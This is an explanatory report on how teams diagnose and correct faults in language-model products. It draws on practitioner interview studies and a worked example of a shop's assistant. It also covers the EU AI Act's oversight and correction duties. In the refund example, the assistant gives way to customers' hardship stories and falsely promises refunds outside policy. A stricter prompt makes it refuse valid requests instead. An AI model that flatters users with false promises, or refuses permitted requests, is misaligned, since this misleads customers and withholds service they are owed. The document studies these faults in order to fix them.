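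- **Plan the evaluation together with the product.** For each part, the team writes down its likeliest failure, how anyone would notice it, and what they could adjust in response.
- **Keep a running record.** The team notes what people observed, what it changed and what happened, and asks experts to explain why an answer is wrong instead of just marking it wrong. One team said that its records had saved weeks of work.
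- **Change one thing at a time.** The team measures the effect of each change before making another, and then keeps or reverses it.

The advice is sensible and takes little effort to follow, but nobody has tested whether teams that adopt it correct more faults. The interviews record what people said they did, and the researchers recruited them largely through professional networks, so the sample may over-represent people who already care about evaluation. The third strategy may also miss faults that have the second cause, because if two parts produce a fault together, changing either one alone may have no visible effect.

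Teams at Microsoft reported these problems too. Nahar and colleagues interviewed 26 people there and emailed a survey to 12,878 more. Only 332 replied, of whom 182 answered the questions about language models, so people who were struggling or keen may be over-represented. Of the respondents, 76.6% reported manual effort in testing, 65.6% found evaluation by language models unreliable, and 36.3% reported that teams lacked proper evaluation or did it inconsistently. (Van der Maden and colleagues misreport two of these figures, citing 76.6% as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing and 36.3% as the share of teams that have proper evaluation.) Staff also disagreed about what counts as a "bug". A data scientist complained that engineers expected a model to pass every test, as ordinary code should, when 63 failures on a benchmark might just show the model's limits.

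Evaluation was therefore still difficult for Microsoft despite its resources, which made a clearer difference to how it released products. All the interviewed teams released new versions in stages, starting with groups inside the company. Before changing a model, one team had to rerun its tests, have people attack the system, get approval from an internal safety board, and then compare the old and new versions with real users.

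Nahar and colleagues treat manual testing as a burden that better tools should reduce, whereas Van der Maden and colleagues think teams will always need informal human judgement, which their participants called "vibe checks", because it picks up qualities that no score captures. Neither study measured which approach leads to better products. More recent evidence is scarce. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software-engineering agents, still names the Microsoft research as the closest earlier work to its own.

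In Help Net Security's *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?*, Christian Debes of the company SPRYFOX says a responsible team should treat a confident wrong answer as a serious incident, check whether similar inputs also fail, and investigate the cause. In Debes's experience, most teams log the answer, perhaps add it to a test set, and move on, because they have a budget for new features but none for investigating old ones. This is one practitioner's impression, and it may undervalue the test set, since a team needs the saved case to tell whether a later change has fixed the fault. Failing to check similar inputs seems the more serious omission, because the team then can't tell whether the problem affects one customer or thousands.

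### One wrong refund, from complaint to release

Suppose a customer bought a kettle from the shop 45 days ago. The shop gives refunds only within 30 days of purchase, but its assistant promises one anyway. The payment software blocks the refund, and the customer complains.

An employee first turns the complaint into a test case by saving the model version and everything the model received: the conversation, the system prompt, the retrieved pages and the order record. When the employee replays the case, the assistant makes the false promise only one time in five. An unchanged assistant would therefore pass a single replay 80% of the time, so the employee needs 14 passes in a row to bring the chance of mistaking it for a fixed one below 5%.

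Those replays cover only one customer and one kettle, so the team writes 200 late requests that vary in product, language and excuse, along with 200 valid requests. It decides what counts as a failure before changing anything. In a guide for deployers, Paul similarly recommends building an automatic check before changing the model.

The saved case offers two suspects. The search had fetched last winter's holiday policy, which allowed sixty days. The system prompt also contains an old sample answer that mentions sixty days. The team tries removing each of them, then both, and later tries two further remedies. These are the (invented) results:

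| Version tested | Late requests promised a refund, out of 200 | Valid requests refused, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 4 |
| Old policy page removed | 37 | 4 |
| Old sample answer removed | 38 | 5 |
| Both removed | 12 | 4 |
| Both removed, strict instruction added | 3 | 24 |
| Both removed, software checks the date | 2 | 3 |

Removing either error alone cuts the false promises from 40 to only 37 or 38, which could easily be chance. A team that reversed every change without a clear benefit would have put both errors back. Removing both cuts the false promises to 12. The diagnosis was useful because it identified two causes the shop could change, and changing them confirmed that it was right.

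Testing combinations of changes takes more work than testing single changes. With six suspect parts, there are six single changes and 15 pairs, or 21 versions to test. At 400 requests per version, that produces 8,400 answers. Software can check whether the assistant promised a refund in each one, but few teams could have experts read them all to judge whether they sound patronising.

The team then reads the 12 remaining failures. In ten of them, the customer mentions a hardship, such as a bereavement. When the team deletes that sentence, the assistant keeps to the policy, and when the team adds it to other late requests, some of those get a promise too. This is a true explanation by Woodward's standard. But the shop cannot delete hardships from its customers' messages, and it cannot change the model weights that make the assistant give way to them.

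More diagnosis would not help the shop much at this point. The developer might trace the tendency to a reward for pleasing users, which could help with its next model, but the shop would still have to choose among the same few remedies. It can find out which one works with the least harm only by testing them.

A strict instruction nearly eliminates the false promises, but the assistant then refuses 24 valid requests instead of four. The date check results in fewer false promises and fewer wrongful refusals than the strict instruction. It would have worked about as well if the model had made the false promises because it miscounted days rather than out of sympathy.

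The team chose the new version because it scored best on the first 400 requests, but some of that score may be luck. The team therefore tests it on 400 different requests before releasing it. They then give the new version to a small share of customers and keep the old one ready in case complaints rise.

If the failure rate holds at 2 in 200 and the shop gets 50 late requests a day, the assistant will still make a false promise about once every two days, and a manager will have to decide whether to honour it. When the developer retires the model, the team will have to run the tests again. But what the team learned about its own documents will be useful with any model, especially when the next holiday policy expires.

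### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats explaining a system and correcting it as separate matters. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems and fall mostly on providers, the companies that develop such systems or put them on the market under their own name.

- **Article 13 concerns information.** Providers must make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions, according to the text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 13 Transparency and Provision of Information to Deployers*.
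- **Article 14 concerns human oversight.** The people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output, override or reverse it, and bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar, as the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out.
- **Article 20 concerns correction.** A provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately bring it into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. If the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes at once, together with the deployer who reported the problem, if there is one. The text is in the European Commission's *Article 20*.

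A provider therefore cannot meet Article 20 just by explaining what went wrong. It also does not have to find the cause before acting, since it can disable the system. In the refund example, removing the old pages would have been a step towards bringing the system into conformity, and suspending the assistant would have been equivalent to disabling it.

The provider of a high-risk product may have built it on another company's model, and so be responsible for correcting weights it cannot change. Article 25 of the EU AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. If a company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell that company about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing, unless the original provider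 had clearly ruled out such use. These rules should make faults easier to diagnose, but they don't give anyone the power to retrain another company's model.

None of these four articles applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The regulation cites delays in technical standards as one reason. High-risk systems already on the market by those dates will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A provider might therefore hesitate to redesign a faulty older system, because doing so could bring it under the Act.

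Debes expects many companies to start with "compliance theater", producing documents that look thorough but don't help anyone understand or audit the system. Articles 14 and 20 should be harder to satisfy with documents alone, because an inspector can check whether the stop button works and whether the provider acted.

The EU AI Act's general transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains that providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. This covers the shop's assistant, which is unlikely to count as high-risk.

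The other rule took effect on 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers systems built for other purposes if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and "to correct observed or reported misuse". Safeguards can include retraining, filters, prompts and limits on use. The rule does not require the provider to explain why the model produced the material.
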